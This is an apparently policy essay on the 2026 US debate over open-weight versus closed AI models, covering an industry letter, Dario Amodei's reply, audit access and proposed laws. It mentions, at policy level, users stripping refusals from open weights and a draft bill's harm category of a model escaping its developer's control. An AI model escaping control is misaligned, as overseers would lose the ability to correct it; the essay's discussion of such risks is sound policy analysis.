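In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese models, Microsoft organized a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison counts 235 signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. OpenAI signed later.

The letter's best argument is that keeping models closed doesn't make them safe. Thieves can steal the weights, customers can misuse the service, and a model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, each model is a single point of failure. Kostanyan compares this with the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in 2024. Open weights let outside researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and they give customers an alternative if a provider fails them. Theft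 of closed weights could be worse than publication in one respect, because the thieves would have the model while most defenders wouldn't.

The signers also defend distillation as a common way to improve and test models. They ask lawmakers not to confuse it with the misuse of another company's work.

Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to win lasting military superiority or repress its own people. In his view, it makes little difference whether that government publishes the weights, since it could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and secret police.

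Amodei is also worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thinks open weights may be riskier in these areas because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the likely attackers aren't legitimate American businesses. He proposes keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects wide access to help attackers more, since an attacker might need only common materials while the defense would take years.

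Both sides would profit from their own recommendations. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that can run anyone's open-weight models, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train and run them. Free weights and permissive distillation rules save small companies a lot of money. OpenAI mainly sells closed models, but it has also published open weights. Anthropic sells closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and denies that this is his aim, but restrictions on chips and distillation could also protect them. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot would help Anthropic's business even if national security fully justified the rules that caused them.

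These interests are a reason to check the arguments but not to reject them. Amodei's argument is stronger on dangerous biology, where a wrong decision to publish can't be reversed. The letter is stronger on dependence, which Amodei discusses only briefly when he agrees that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He also focuses on authoritarian governments and leaves out what an elected government might do to users, although his own company had lost two models to one a month earlier.

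The two agree more than the public argument suggested. Neither supports a general ban, and Amodei was encouraged by industry proposals to test the most capable models whether or not their weights are open. The difficult part is deciding what an open-weight model would have to do to pass these tests.

### Who can check the providers

Users can't examine a provider the way it can examine their conversations. The World Economic Forum article criticizes closed laboratories for writing their own tests, grading the results and then asking the public to trust them. This slightly overstates the problem, since government institutes and outside companies test some closed models. But these testers mostly depend on the developer's permission, and in June Britain's AI Security Institute lost its access partway through its tests.

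Anyone with an account can send a closed model questions and publish the answers, which can reveal bias or dangerous advice. However, the provider may change the model before somebody else repeats the test, or ban a researcher whose questions look like an attack. Researchers also can't retrain the model to see what it would do without its refusals.

With open weights, nobody needs permission to run or repeat tests like CrowdStrike's. Researchers can also study the model's internal calculations, alter them and measure what happens. But the weights are billions of numbers, and without the training data an outsider often can't tell why the model gives a particular answer.

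Open weights also don't make the companies that host them easier to inspect. Suppose Amazon runs Kimi K3.1 Pro for a business and uses a classifier to watch for misuse. Researchers can test Kimi on their own machines, but they can't tell how often Amazon's classifier flags innocent people, how many employees read the flagged requests or how long Amazon keeps them. To find out, they would need the same kind of access to Amazon as they would need to OpenAI. An audit of a cloud provider therefore has to cover its monitoring, appeals and records as well as its model.

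The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require some large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic took the opposite side from Google and OpenAI. Regular audits suit cloud models because the provider can fix a problem before the next audit. If an audit finds a problem in open weights after they are published, people can be warned, but the developer can't fix their copies.

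### What proposed laws would do

American proposals for controlling AI differ in how they would affect cloud services and downloaded models.

| Proposal | Status | Effect on closed cloud models | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies | In force | American providers may gain customers | Agencies must stop using DeepSeek, but private users can continue |
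| Wider bans on Chinese models in government | Before Congress in October | American providers would gain more customers | Government suppliers would have to avoid many Chinese models and some models based on them |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July | Licensed evaluators would assess developers | An evaluation could stop a release only if it came before publication |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September | The government could block a release, and the company could go to court | The government would have to act before publication |
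| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, with changes promised | The government would need a court order to block a model | The court would have to act before publication |

#### Bans on Chinese models

The United States has not banned the public from using Chinese models. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found in mid-October that no listing over distillation had followed.

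Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order dated July 24 and published on October 20. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, including other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models, but they can ask for exceptions. The order does not affect private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it stretched the idea of national security too far.

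The order treats two different risks alike. An employee who uses DeepSeek's own app sends government information to a Chinese company, but an agency that runs the weights on a disconnected machine sends nothing, so spying isn't a good reason to remove the weights from that machine. Hidden flaws like those CrowdStrike found might be a good reason, but testing could address them, and American models may have flaws too.

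Two bills would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on those models. A section of the Senate's defense bill would cover models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from theirs. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

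The rule on derived models would be hard to follow. A small software company might download a model from Hugging Face without knowing that it was a merge of a Qwen model and two others. To be safe, the company could avoid open weights altogether and buy access from OpenAI or Anthropic. A law aimed at Chinese influence would then make American companies more dependent on a few American providers. It would do little about criminals, because it applies to companies that sell software to the Pentagon.

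#### Testing before release

Mandatory testing is more even-handed than a ban on one country's models, but its effect on open weights depends on what counts as passing. If developers had to show that users can't remove a model's safeguards, no open-weight model could pass, and the law would in practice ban publishing capable ones. If developers had to show that an altered version adds little to what people can already do, many could pass. For a closed model, testers would also need to examine the provider's filters and monitoring, because these help keep it safe.

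The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties, would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. It would set standards for the evaluators, license them, and override some state laws on advanced AI. Testing only the most capable models would spare small developers the expense. However, a threshold based only on general ability could miss a small model trained specifically for hacking.

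#### The Senate draft

In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care". Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that, under one version, the commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

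A cloud provider would probably find it easier to meet a duty of care. OpenAI could show that it monitors users and bans dangerous ones, while a developer that publishes weights can do neither. Because some users will predictably remove a model's refusals, a court might decide that reasonable steps include not publishing the model. The law could avoid this by letting developers rely on filtered training data, tests of altered versions and evidence that similar models are already available.

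*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. That would make the tests less dependent on the companies but give more power to a government that had already suspended two models without publishing its evidence.

The talks soon stopped. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on September 29 that the committee would not act before the November election. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, said any committee vote would have to come between the election and the start of the new Congress. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so a bill that passes next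 year may look quite different.

#### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Stanciuc (2026) summarizes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No agency except the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

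These rules would give cloud users much more protection than they had in June. A jailbreak that exposed minor software flaws would be unlikely to meet the threshold, so Legion would probably have kept Fable 5. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its users.

Safety advocates objected that the draft would protect Anthropic too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but didn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also let outside evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from the companies they evaluate. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they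 would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim also criticizes the draft for overriding state laws without letting the Commerce Department write stronger standards later, though he approves of its sections on security and on models that escape.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that its draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would change it. He added that the draft left out some measures the company would like to see in law, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied, because a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept.

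The critics are right about the evaluators, and requiring an imminent threat before blocking a model would work particularly badly for open weights. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. A court might decide that the danger isn't imminent and allow the release. If a threat appeared later, the Commerce Department could return to court and a judge could order a cloud provider to switch the model off, but the court couldn't switch off published weights. A law that required an imminent threat before suspending a cloud service could still protect users from a repeat of what happened in June, but its test for publishing weights would need to cover threats that aren't yet imminent.
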